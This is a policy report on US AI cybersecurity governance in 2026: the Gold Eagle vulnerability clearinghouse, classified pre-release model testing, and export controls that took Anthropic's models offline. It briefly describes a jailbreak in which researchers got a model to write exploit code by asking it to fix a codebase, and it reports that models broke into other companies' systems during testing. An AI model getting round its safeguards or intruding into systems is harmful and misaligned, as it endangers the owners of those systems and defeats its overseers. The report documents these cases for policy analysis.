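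Installing patches is slow too. CISA keeps a catalogue of flaws that attackers have already used and sets deadlines for federal agencies to fix them. A security specialist quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *US Launches Gold Eagle to Coordinate AI-Driven Vulnerability Management* says the catalogue has more than 1,600 entries and agencies are missing deadlines. Attackers also move quickly, and Cybersecurity Dive cites a March finding by the security firm Mandiant that patches came an average of seven days after the first exploits, the programs or techniques that take advantage of a flaw.

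If maintainers can repair only a small share of the flaws AI finds, it matters a great deal which ones they repair first. A flaw that gives strangers control of a water plant needs immediate repair, even if that delays work on one in an obscure image viewer.

### What the order asked for

Section 2(d) of Executive Order 14409 gave the Treasury 30 days to form an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse" in consultation with the National Cyber Director, the NSA and CISA. The order requires the clearinghouse to discover and validate software flaws, set priorities for repairing them and distributing the patches, and coordinate scanning so that participants don't all search the same software. It does this "in voluntary collaboration" with the AI industry and operators of critical infrastructure.

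Those words are the main protection a participant gets from the order. The better-known clause ruling out mandatory licensing applies to section 3, on early access to models, not to the clearinghouse. But the order creates no duty to report flaws, and the White House launch statement of 14 July described Gold Eagle as using the government's "existing authorities and resources". Officials therefore had no new legal power over a company that stayed out.

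### One flaw, from report to repair

Officials have published few details of how this works. At the end of July, K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026) noted that the administration had issued no guidance on how companies could take part, how confidential their participation would be, or how officials would set priorities. An example can still illustrate the main steps. Suppose a bank uses a frontier model to scan software it depends on, and the model finds a flaw in an open-source library for opening compressed files. Hospitals, a water utility and a dozen commercial products use the same library.

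The bank can report the flaw directly to the library's maintainers. Dan Lorenc, chief executive of the software security firm Chainguard, says most finders will do this. If the bank wants a government coordinator, the established route is the CERT Coordination Center's *Vulnerability Information and Coordination Environment (VINCE)*, a web platform for handling disclosures. The center is part of Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute and has coordinated disclosures since 1988. Its *Vulnerability Reporting Form* suits someone reporting a single flaw. The form asks for the product's version, a technical description and the conditions for an attack, and accepts one file of up to 10 megabytes.

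Gold Eagle adds a way to submit AI-generated reports in bulk, for scans that produce hundreds of findings overnight. CISA still tells people with a traditional report to use VINCE, according to *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley.

Software checks the bank's report for duplicates among those already received. Other companies may have scanned the same library with the same model that week, and merging their reports saves the maintainers from reading the same finding more than once. CISA and the Treasury launched this software together (Jamison, 2026, *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*), and the Software Engineering Institute helped build the intake platform. Accounts differ on where the reports are sorted. CISA says Gold Eagle sorts them and passes qualifying ones to VINCE, while an institute employee told Cybersecurity Dive that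 VINCE would do the analysis.

**Validation.** Someone then confirms that the flaw is real. A senior White House official, quoted in The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*, said that "a team of industry and government engineers" would triage, prioritize and fix flaws. Lorenc thinks the worry about false reports is "probably a bit outdated", because users of Mythos and similar models have learned to separate real flaws from nonsense. Moussouris thinks validation is still largely human work. Both could be right if experienced users now send good reports but others still don't.

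**Ranking.** CISA and the CERT Coordination Center already share a method called Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization, which sorts flaws by urgency without numerical scores. Gold Eagle may use it, though officials have not published their criteria. The bank's flaw would presumably rank high because hospitals and a utility depend on the library.

**Notice to the vendor.** A report that meets the requirements for coordinated disclosure becomes a case in VINCE, where coordinators can discuss it privately with the maintainers and the makers of affected products. Under an older version of the programme's rules, CISA will negotiate the publication date with vendors where necessary. CISA scheduled its own successor to VINCE, called VINCE-NT, for 17 September 2026. Since 17 November, anyone who wants CISA to act on a report has had to use VINCE-NT.

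**Patch.** The library's maintainers write the repair, perhaps with help from the clearinghouse's engineers. Many maintainers are volunteers. The day after Gold Eagle's launch, CISA, the NSA and agencies from Britain, the Netherlands and Japan published *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026), which advises software makers on receiving reports from researchers. Moussouris criticized the advice for leaving out the standard on how companies handle reports internally. She co-wrote that standard, but it does cover the stage where the backlog builds up.

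**Distribution.** Finally, the hospitals, the utility and the other users have to hear about the patch and install it. But a patch also shows attackers where the flaw was, and hackers can now use AI to build an exploit within minutes. In July, officials were still creating a way to tell operators about flaws without leaking them. Many operators also don't know what their software contains. In 2021, attackers exploited a flaw in Log4j, a widely used open-source logging tool, and CISA and industry needed months to find and fix the affected products, according to CyberScoop's *White House details ‘Gold Eagle’ clearinghouse for AI cyber threats*.

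Gold Eagle may have too few people to run it, even if its design works. Moussouris told Cybersecurity Dive that the CERT Coordination Center lacks funding for enough analysts to handle a programme of this size. Without more money, reports could wait weeks or months for review.

### Where pressure could enter

Everyone in the example can formally decline. The bank can keep its finding to itself, the maintainers can ignore the notice, and the utility can leave the patch uninstalled. Pressure is more likely to come from what officials learn and publish than from a direct order.

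Ranking flaws is an obvious way for the government to put informal pressure on operators, even without threats. Once the government has called a flaw urgent, an operator that leaves it open will have trouble defending the choice to a regulator, an insurer or a court after a break-in. This matters more because, as Moussouris points out, the government's list can't be right for everyone. CISA's own directive on prioritizing updates uses four criteria, and by her count two or three of them depend on the organisation applying them. A hospital with good reasons to patch in a different order from a bank could therefore have to justify its choice.

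CISA's directives bind only federal civilian agencies, but in its notices about flaws already under attack, CISA "strongly urges" all organisations to fix them promptly. A further directive, reported in August 2026, tells agencies to repair flaws missing from the CVE list as well (*Policy Pulse*, 2026). Wiley's lawyers call the directives a useful framework for private companies. Following them is so far voluntary for those companies, although some earlier voluntary security guidance later became binding.

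Financial firms are closest to facing real pressure. New York's Department of Financial Services, a state regulator, has recommended that the firms it supervises review whether frontier AI means they need to find and repair flaws faster. That falls well short of requiring them to join Gold Eagle.

Consumer Finance Monitor, a legal blog, predicts that federal bank supervisors may come to see participation in Gold Eagle, or at least attention to its warnings, as part of sound risk management. It adds that future guidance from the banking agencies, their joint examination council or CISA could well cite the programme. K&L Gates foresees "new expectations" on reporting and repair times for infrastructure operators, and advises companies to consider whether regulators might use what they submit. Law firms have some interest in making clients anxious, but the forecast is plausible, because bank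 examiners already look at how quickly a bank installs patches and could start asking about Gold Eagle without any new rule.

The Treasury runs the clearinghouse and also contains the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks. Section 2(d) gives that office no part in Gold Eagle, but a bank that receives an invitation from the Treasury will probably consider how its supervisor might react before answering.

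Frontier developers have a different worry, since the Department of War is both a partner in Gold Eagle and a possible customer. Officials said at the launch that the programme would use Anthropic's Mythos to look for flaws. CPO Magazine reported that Anthropic was still on a federal blacklist at the time, even though the NSA and CISA were reportedly using Mythos on government code and networks. A company trying to get off a blacklist has good reason to cooperate, but there is no public evidence that anyone made cooperation with Gold Eagle a condition of removal.

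### A store of unpatched flaws

Gold Eagle also has to store reports while vendors work on fixes. Anyone who broke into that store would have a list of ways into other people's systems, which Moussouris calls a "bug jackpot". The government's own record adds to the concern, because keys to CISA's cloud accounts sat in a public code repository for six months.

Companies might also fear that an intelligence agency will keep a flaw for its own hacking. The US government decides such cases through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, in which agencies argue over whether to disclose a flaw or keep it secret. Healey writes in *The U.S. Government and Zero-Day Vulnerabilities* that disclosure has been the default since January 2014, and an agency that wants secrecy has to argue for it. Flaws reported to CISA for coordinated disclosure don't go through this process, so agencies cannot use it to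 keep them secret.

That exemption should cover the bank's flaw once it becomes a case in VINCE. It is less clear whether it covers reports that Gold Eagle receives but does not pass on, or flaws that the government finds itself, which is also part of the clearinghouse's job under the order. A published rule that Gold Eagle sends every flaw it receives or finds to the software's vendor would remove most of the doubt.

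Companies have some reason to trust the Software Engineering Institute because it is a federally funded research centre, which must act independently and generally may not compete with private industry. But its sponsor is the Department of War, and K&L Gates notes that such centres must fully disclose their affairs to their sponsor. It is unclear how that duty fits with a promise of confidentiality to a software company. There is no public evidence that anyone has diverted a report.

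Doubts like these could discourage companies from taking part. In GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring 'Machine Speed' to Cyber Defense*, Shane Barney, a former federal security chief now at Keeper Security, said there was little detail on how the government would protect firms that report voluntarily. He thought firms might be most hesitant to report flaws that have no fix yet, which are the ones a clearinghouse most needs to receive. The 2015 Sharing Act addresses part of this concern when it is in force and its conditions are met.

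### Whether the flaws need a central clearinghouse

The Internet Governance Project, a research group at Georgia Tech, argued in June that Washington should not build a clearinghouse. Its main evidence is Automated Indicator Sharing, the government's feed for data about attacks. The number of participants fell 65 percent from its 2020 peak to 18 federal participants and 87 others in 2024, and one private platform supplied 89 percent of the public collection. The group prefers the approach of Project Glasswing, in which companies searched and repaired their own code.

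The feed's decline is a reason to doubt that many companies will join Gold Eagle. It is weaker evidence against coordinating disclosure, because the feed sends indicators such as malicious addresses to everyone connected to it, often without enough context to act on, while a coordinator takes a particular flaw to the few people able to repair it. Glasswing is better evidence for decentralised finding than for decentralised fixing, since few of the flaws on Anthropic's dashboard had patches. The dashboard may, however, leave out repairs that partners made to their own systems.

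The group also objects that the clearinghouse and the order's early-access provisions together form a "centralized gatekeeping regime" that would slow the release of useful models. That criticism fits early access much better than Gold Eagle, which does not control when developers release models. A company that distrusts Gold Eagle can also keep reporting flaws to vendors directly.

Shane Tews of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that generally favours free markets, is concerned that government would be too slow. In *AI Cybersecurity Can’t Wait for Washington*, written days before Trump signed the order, Tews (2026) cites Anthropic's decision in May to let Glasswing partners share findings with regulators, open-source maintainers and the public. The company had previously bound them to secrecy, partly at their own request. Tews doubts that a federal agency could have changed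 course so quickly, but also wants standing channels through which officials receive flaws from programmes like Glasswing as they emerge, and wants government to fill gaps that industry cannot or will not fill. A modest version of Gold Eagle could do both, so the disagreement is mostly about who should lead.

Supporters of a coordinator point to the volume of reports and the wasted effort. Gunter Ollmann, chief technology officer of the security firm Cobalt, told Infosecurity Magazine that duplicate scanning takes time that analysts could spend on repairs. The Internet Governance Project itself reports that speakers at a congressional panel in June widely agreed that overwhelmed organisations needed some mechanism to help them.

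Industry started its own projects around the time of Gold Eagle's launch. The Linux Foundation set up Akrites to coordinate disclosure, Chainguard set up Athena to organise findings, and IBM and Red Hat began selling fixes through Lightwell. Alex Stamos, chief security officer of the AI coding security firm Corridor, thinks the private sector is doing "a great job" and that government doesn't need to step in. But the projects overlap, so someone who finds a flaw now has several places to report it. Lorenc, whose company runs one of the projects, expects "some flowchart about who you tell in what order".

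Gold Eagle will probably help least with duplicate scanning. As Moussouris says, "deconfliction only works on the people inside the tent", and researchers around the world will go on scanning whatever they like. She thinks a realistic gain would be to stop federal agencies from duplicating each other's work. The government can help more with setting priorities, because it knows which industries foreign hackers and criminal gangs target, and it can warn a small utility that has no security team. But setting priorities is also the function most likely to become a standard that companies feel bound to follow.

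Some of the criticism is about the Treasury. Stamos would rather rebuild CISA, which Congress chose for this job but which has since lost staff and partnerships. Moussouris says the Treasury has neither the mission nor the working relationships that disclosure depends on. In the Treasury's favour, it had early contact with organisations facing the problem, because large banks were among the first companies to use Mythos.

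At the outset, Moussouris urged officials to record how many flaws vendors repair, how long patches take and how often the same bugs return, so that people could later tell whether the programme had helped. The White House announced in July that Gold Eagle had begun taking in and ranking flaws, but gave no numbers. A month later, Cybersecurity Dive found its value still unclear. By December 2026 the government appears to have published no count of the reports received, the duplicates removed or the flaws patched.

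## Government testing of models before release

Gold Eagle deals with flaws that AI models have already found. Testing before release involves the government more deeply in a developer's business, because officials examine an unreleased product and learn roughly when the company hopes to launch it. Since 2024, CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, has examined models under agreements with their developers. In June 2026, Executive Order 14409 added a separate testing process led by the NSA.

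### CAISI's agreements with developers

OpenAI and Anthropic were the first companies to sign testing agreements, in August 2024, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*. The agreements gave NIST, CAISI's parent agency, access to each company's major new models before and after public release. The Congressional Research Service notes that the agreements did not provide for public transparency about the testing and did not include every frontier developer. The May 2026 agreements added three more companies, but NIST did not announce any steps to give the public more information about results.

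CAISI also renegotiated the older agreements to reflect directives from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and the administration's AI Action Plan. The new administration could reopen the terms because no statute fixes them.

Under the agreements, CAISI tests models for capabilities and risks that affect national security, not just hacking. It also does research with the companies and can keep assessing a model after its release. Experts from other agencies can take part through the TRAINS Taskforce, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings. NIST announced no time limit on tests and no power to delay a launch. It referred to "voluntary product improvements", which suggests that testers report their findings to the developer, who decides how to respond.

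Little is publicly known about what the testing has found. NIST's announcement in May gave the number of evaluations but no results, so outsiders cannot tell from it whether a test ever led a company to fix something or postpone a launch. Such information may since have become even harder to get. De Mooy (2026) writes in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that days after Trump signed the order, the administration reportedly told CAISI to stop issuing public reports of its assessments.

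Officials wanted every large developer to take part. According to *We hope to sign the agreement soon* (Hale, 2026), the White House pressed Meta in June to submit its models for voluntary review, as OpenAI, Google and others had done. Public pressure is unpleasant for a company, though much weaker than a legal order. Companies also know that CAISI belongs to the department that administers export controls, and their lawyers could worry about that connection even if it doesn't influence the testers.

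Some opponents of regulation support CAISI's approach. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, endorsed a suggestion by the policy writers Dean Ball and Kevin Frazier in May that developers share models with materially new capabilities a few weeks before release. The government could then identify threats and coordinate a response without a new law. The institute also warned that a regulatory choke point, however well meant, would become a political tool for a later administration. The order's framework is close to what Ball and Frazier suggested, except that it uses a classified threshold and lets officials help decide who receives the model next.

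### How section 3 works

Section 3 of the White House order gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to set up the new arrangement. They had to consult several bodies, including the Commerce Department, acting through NIST. Oddly, the order does not mention CAISI, which NIST had described four weeks earlier as industry's primary point of contact for testing.

The agencies first needed a benchmark, a standard set of tests for comparing models. Under section 3(a) it is classified and measures only "advanced cyber capabilities", so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would fall outside it. The agencies then had to set the threshold above which a model counts as a covered frontier model. The director of the NSA makes the final decision after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, CISA and others in the Department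 of War. Neither the Treasury nor the Commerce Department is on that list.

The order gives the NSA director "such a determination" just after mentioning the threshold, so the director can clearly set the threshold, but it is less clear that the director can also rule on each model. This may not matter much in practice, since anyone who wanted to overrule the NSA would have to dispute the results of the classified tests.

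Secrecy keeps the tests from attackers and stops developers from training a model to do well or badly on them. De Mooy accepts that some technical detail should stay classified but argues that the threshold should be public. For decades, export-control rules have set public limits, such as the length of an encryption key, while the government kept its assessment methods secret. The closest equivalent in AI is the amount of computation used to train a model. An earlier federal threshold was 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and the European Union's AI Act uses 10²⁵. A developer knows this figure before training starts, but it is a crude guide to danger because better algorithms can produce a more capable model with the same computation, and inexpensive further training can change what a finished model can do. The NSA's approach measures the ability that worries officials, but a developer cannot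 be sure whether its model crosses the threshold until someone has tested it.

Suppose a developer wants to release a new model to trusted partners on 1 March 2027 and to the public on 1 April.

While a model is still in development, the company can ask the government to determine whether the model is covered. It doesn't have to ask, and officials have no deadline for replying. A company whose model is obviously weak at hacking could skip this step. But a company whose model is near the threshold has a strong reason to ask, because the threshold is a classified number and the company would otherwise have to guess it. Officials will therefore learn about some models that turn out not to be covered.

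If the model is covered, the company can give the government access to it for up to 30 days before its planned release to "other trusted partners". In the example, access could begin on 30 January.

**Partner access.** The company and the government choose the partners together, and the partners receive the model on 1 March. This stage has no time limit. Even on the company's own schedule, general release comes about two months after the government first sees the model.

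Many accounts simplify this. De Mooy writes of access for up to thirty days "before release". *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, cites a White House summary and describes up to 30 days of early access, shared by the government and its partners, before public release. On that description, the model in the example would be public by 1 March. The signed text allows a longer wait and sets no timetable for a developer that wants to skip the partners and release to everyone at once.

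If the 90 days in the earlier draft also ended with release to partners, the government's access in the example could have begun on 1 December 2026. Developers were releasing new models every few months in 2026, so a 90-day wait could have used up much of the time in which a model was worth a premium. A shorter review may leave too little time to identify risks, which the Congressional Research Service lists among the possible gaps in the scheme. Thirty days is probably enough to run a fixed set of hacking tests, but Project Glasswing's backlog of patches suggests it is much less likely to be enough to fix the problems they reveal.

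The order makes access subject to "appropriate" requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure. The mention of "use" is the closest it comes to the use limit in the 2015 Sharing Act, but the order leaves the rule itself to be written later. The Congressional Research Service expects that participants may face more probing questions about a model's design, its training data and the results of the company's own attempts to break its safeguards. It also warns that storing these details together in federal systems could attract attackers. The order does not settle whether the Commerce Department could use a developer's answers to justify an export control, which the developer would want to know before answering.

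### What the legal clauses leave open

Section 3(c) is the administration's main written assurance that the framework is voluntary. It provides that nothing in "this section" may be construed to authorize a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new AI models.

The clause stops an official from citing section 3 as the legal basis for a licence, but it doesn't forbid licensing or affect powers that come from elsewhere. Just Security points out that the administration could not lawfully have created a licence without invoking an existing statute, which the order does not do, or getting a new one from Congress. The administration therefore gives up very little power through the clause. The word "mandatory" narrows the clause further, because a company that delays a launch at an official's request has not formally obeyed a mandatory requirement, even if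 it feared the consequences of refusing.

Under section 5(a), nothing in the order may impair or affect "the authority granted by law to an executive department or agency". Executive orders routinely contain this clause, but here it meant that the Commerce Department kept its export controls and the Pentagon kept its power to exclude suppliers. Either could use those powers against a developer that declined to take part, if the underlying statute allowed it.

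The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, sees "a stark contradiction" between the order and the export controls that the Commerce Department put on Anthropic's models ten days later. The controls are consistent with the order's wording, since section 3(c) restricts only section 3 and export controls rest on other law, but they are hard to reconcile with what an ordinary reader would take the order to promise. An administration that wanted to give developers real assurance could have written that no agency would use any of its powers to penalize a company for declining to take part.

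Section 5(c) prevents anyone from suing on the basis of the order, so a developer could not use the order to sue if the NSA wrongly classed its model as covered, officials kept their access for 45 days, or an employee passed details of the model to a competitor. The developer might still have a claim under trade-secret law, or under a confidentiality agreement if officials had signed one. The terms a company negotiates before handing over its model therefore protect it much more than the order does.

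De Mooy notes that the order also does not define when the 30-day period starts, what would justify an extension, or what happens if the period expires without an answer. In the example, officials might ask on 1 March for two more weeks. The developer could lawfully refuse and send the model to its partners. Officials could then look for another power to stop it. Both sides know this, and the developer has much more to lose from a mistake.

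Developers may also take part for reasons other than fear. De Mooy expects that developers may want to tell customers that a model completed the government's review, and a bank choosing between two models might well care. The Congressional Research Service says participants may get closer security cooperation from military and civilian agencies. A company's decision to submit its model is therefore weak evidence that anyone pressured the company.

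### What is known about the August framework

On 3 August, a White House official told Reuters that the tests were ready but did not immediately explain what the government would measure or how it would report results (Rozen, 2026, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*). Only days earlier, Anthropic and OpenAI had disclosed that their models had broken into other companies' systems during testing, which made the risk more concrete than it had been in June. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) adds that the White House would not disclose who had seen the framework or when companies would start using it. Most of what is known about its contents comes from people who spoke to reporters anonymously.

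Officials presented the framework to companies at the White House on 4 August. According to 高, more than ten companies attended, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft, and officials gave the details only to those present. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had visited the week before to discuss the tests and the company's upcoming models, a company spokesperson told Reuters. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026), drawing on reporting by the news site Semafor, states that smaller and open-source developers were mostly absent from these talks. Meta and Nvidia both publish open models and were invited, so a company's size seems to have mattered more than its views on openness.

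The best-supported detail about the framework is that it exempts open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) cites three people familiar with the policy who told Politico about the exemption. *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026) reported the same exemption in the Wall Street Journal. 高 cites two people with knowledge of the meeting, who said administration advisers told companies that they would not test open-weight models for the time being, which leaves room to add them later.

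Section 3 contains no such exemption for open models, and the exemption is hard to defend on security grounds alone. A test before release is the last chance to act on what it shows about an open model, because users can remove the model's safeguards and the developer cannot recall it, whereas a closed model can be withdrawn or given tighter safeguards after launch. The exemption does have practical arguments in its favor. Dahlkamp and colleagues note that open models did not yet match the best American closed ones, so few of them would probably have crossed the threshold in August anyway. Chinese developers, who publish many of the strongest open models, would have been very unlikely to send them to the NSA. The exemption looks tolerable while open models lag behind closed ones, but much less so if they catch up.

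Ramkumar also gives the fullest account of which closed models would be covered. Developers would submit American models with "state-of-the-art" hacking and security abilities, judged on performance benchmarks. People familiar with the matter thought this would include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google but perhaps not Meta or Elon Musk's SpaceX, and that a company and the White House might interpret the phrase differently. If the standard is relative, it will rise as models improve, and a model with the abilities that caused alarm in April 2026 could one day be released untested because several others were better. A fixed level of ability would avoid that, but it would gradually bring in more companies. Without the text, it is impossible to tell which kind of standard the NSA chose.

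Industry executives told the Journal that it would be risky to bypass the review, particularly if safety concerns came up afterwards. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told Yicai that the White House was running a "soft compliance" system, in which a company has no room to refuse once officials decide that its model threatens national security. That is a prediction about how officials would behave, and no company is publicly known to have tested it by refusing. But the executives' caution is evidence that companies saw refusal as risky.

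It is also unclear whether the framework was finished. The White House called it complete, but people at the meeting were reportedly still discussing whether to hold another one to settle details. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, Lutnick and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross led the work together, with no single official in charge. A company unhappy with one official's decision could in principle appeal to another, but the three could also give it different answers.

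Later attempts to learn more produced little. A records request yielded 132 pages in September, nearly all blacked out, according to *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026). The administration later declined to produce key documents, according to *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (The Information). In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed as unknown which models the framework covers, who has a copy, and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question matters to allies such as Britain, whose AI Security Institute also tests frontier models.

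### Choosing the trusted partners

Most of the argument over section 3 has been about whether the government can delay a model. The government's power to help choose who gets early access has received less attention, but it may be used more often, because that choice comes up for every covered model that goes through the framework.

Early access to a model is valuable. A bank with a strong hacking model can search its own systems for flaws before criminals have anything as good. A security firm can build products around the model and sell them on the day of general release, when its rivals are just starting. Both advantages grow the longer the partner stage lasts.

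Before the order, developers chose their own partners. Anthropic picked the launch partners for Project Glasswing, and no published rule supported the White House's objection in April to a wider group. Section 3(b)(iii) gives officials a recognized role, since the developer is to "collaborate with the Federal Government to select trusted partners". The stated aims are to promote "secure innovation" and strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. The order sets no criteria for choosing among applicants and no procedure for applying. It also does not settle whose choice prevails if the company wants a partner that officials reject. In theory, the company can insist, because the framework is voluntary.

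OpenAI's limited preview of GPT-5.6 in June shows how hard it is to tell whether the company or the government decides who gets early access to a model. In a statement quoted by the Center for American Progress, OpenAI announced a small group of partners "whose participation has been shared with the government". That could mean OpenAI chose the partners and sent officials a list, or that officials approved the list. According to one report, officials had to approve access case by case. If so, the government had something much closer to a veto than OpenAI's wording suggested.

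De Mooy calls the list of approved organisations potentially the most consequential feature of the process, and in essence an industrial policy without accountability. De Mooy estimates that roughly 100 organisations had access in August, but this figure is uncertain because Project Glasswing alone had more members than that after its June expansion. Whatever the exact number, De Mooy's complaint about missing criteria still applies, because researchers, smaller firms and civil society groups have no way to show that they qualify.

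The order does not require officials to publish the list of who gets early access or record why they chose anyone on it, so outsiders could not check for favouritism. The Center for American Progress, a political opponent of the administration, gives hypothetical examples in which an administration grants early access to the Republican National Committee before an election but refuses the Democratic one, or favours a developer in which the president's family has invested. A party committee would fit poorly with the order's stated aims. Less dramatic favouritism seems more likely, for instance towards companies that already have security clearances and people in Washington who can contact officials.

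Leaving the choice entirely to developers has drawbacks too. A developer will tend to think of its large customers, whereas officials may know, as with Gold Eagle, that foreign hackers are interested in a small water utility. Section 2(c) of the order directs CISA to make it easier for state and local authorities, rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities to get security tools, including covered frontier models "where appropriate". Smaller defenders would be better off than under a purely private scheme if officials used their influence over the partner list mainly to add organisations like these, but the order leaves officials equally free to exclude organisations.

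The government is also a customer for advanced models. On 5 June Trump signed a memorandum directing national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models "broadly available" to their staff, according to the Congressional Research Service. The NSA, which sets the threshold, also spies on foreign computer networks. Under section 3 it could have a powerful hacking model up to a month before the hospitals and banks that need it for defence. The "use" requirements, which the order left to the framework, determine whether the NSA may use the model during that month only for testing or also for its own operations.

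## Export controls on Anthropic and the delayed release of GPT-5.6

Executive Order 14409 formally left developers free to release models whenever they liked. Within a month of the signing, Anthropic and OpenAI had both kept their newest models from the general public, Anthropic under a formal government order and OpenAI at officials' request. Officials improvised in both cases because the testing framework did not exist yet.

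### How Anthropic's models went offline

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model, on Tuesday 9 June. Fable has strong safeguards against misuse and went on general sale, while Mythos has fewer and went only to a small number of Project Glasswing partners. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and several private organisations spent weeks before the launch helping the company try to break Fable's safeguards. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports that officials had told Anthropic the release would be the first test case for the new executive order.

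Amazon researchers then found a jailbreak for Fable's safeguards. Anthropic says they essentially asked Fable to read a codebase and fix its flaws. The model identified several vulnerabilities and in one case wrote code showing how to exploit one. Amazon took its concerns to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026).

On Friday 12 June officials telephoned Anthropic, and the two sides have given very different accounts of the calls. A senior official told Fox Business that the company did not take the problem seriously and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was unreachable at a wellness retreat. A source close to Anthropic denied that there was a retreat and said executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes. The source also said that officials gave no details on the first call and only asked the company to take Fable 5 down within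 90 minutes. The Executive Brief's *In 24 hours, White House exports controls hit Anthropic’s Fable 5*, a second-hand summary of press reports, says that Amodei asked for more time and information, and that Bessent told him he was making a "bad decision". People on both sides say that officials made a request before they issued an order.

The order reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm. In a letter obtained by Bloomberg, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told the company it needed a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, and threatened criminal and civil penalties (News Times, 2026). The restriction applied worldwide, including to people in the United States who were neither citizens nor lawful residents, among them some of Anthropic's own employees.

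Americans were still allowed to use both models, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time. An account registered in Ohio might belong to a visiting Canadian student, and any answer sent to that student could have broken the law. The company therefore switched off both models for everyone that evening. If the Anthropic source is right about the first call, this was what officials had originally asked for.

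Lutnick's letter did not explain the danger, so the public learned the government's reasons mainly from anonymous officials. They told Fox Business that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked the full hacking abilities of Anthropic's more advanced model. Anthropic replied that the technique had turned up a few minor, known flaws. It later tested eight other models on the same material and reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that all eight, including its own small model Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could write the same exploit demonstration.

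Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but other companies can check it. The law firm Spencer Fane also notes in *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) that more than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated. On the public evidence, Anthropic's technical argument is stronger, but officials may have had classified evidence against it.

### What export-control law covers

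The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require a licence before a company sends sensitive technology abroad. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security usually sets these requirements through published rules and lists. It can also send an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it now needs a licence for certain exports. Just Security notes that the department has used these letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China.

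The bureau can issue a letter much faster than a rule, and with fewer people's agreement. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau, told a House committee in July that the letter to Anthropic went through no interagency review and that the law did not require one. The State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications, did not have to sign it.

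Export law also treats some transfers of technology inside the United States as exports. If an engineer in San Francisco gives controlled technology to a colleague from India, the law may treat that as an export to India. Lawyers call this a "deemed export", and this rule is why Anthropic's foreign employees lost access too.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the two legal grounds Lutnick relied on. One allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other allows the bureau to require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, such as China and Russia.

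The main legal question is whether using a model over the internet counts as an export. Sending someone a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, probably does, but Fable customers receive only the model's answers. In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, the bureau told companies that remote use of cloud software was not an export, and those opinions were still on its website in June 2026. Congress was also considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would give the bureau authority over remote access. Mayer Brown reasonably infers from this that lawmakers thought the bureau lacked that authority.

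In reply, the department will probably argue that access amounts to a transfer of the technology because a rival could use the answers to distil the model, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* The essay considers this argument weak because the export rules exclude object code, the machine-readable form of a program, from deemed exports, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes work back from it to the source code. Lawfare describes another argument, that certain answers, such as working attack code, might themselves be controlled technology. That would be a good reason to control those answers, but a weaker one for stopping foreigners from using Fable for tasks such as summarising a contract.

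The order's breadth is also hard to defend. A rule about military intelligence in a handful of countries does not obviously justify a ban on every foreigner, and Mayer Brown's lawyers know of no precedent for one. But no court had ruled on these questions when Anthropic had to decide what to do, and the company faced penalties including prosecution if it misjudged the law. Such risks can make a doubtful legal power almost as effective at securing compliance as a solid one.

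### The terms on which access returned

Mythos 5 was the first model to return. On 26 June, Lutnick sent a second letter that let Anthropic supply it to organisations on an attached list, and to the foreign employees of both those organisations and Anthropic (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). The list included major US firms and government agencies, according to Reddie (2026). Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time".

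Officials may have cared mostly about who was using the model. That would help explain this order of events, which is otherwise odd because Amazon had found the problem in Fable and Mythos has fewer safeguards. Officials could review a list of Mythos users, but almost anyone could open a Fable account.

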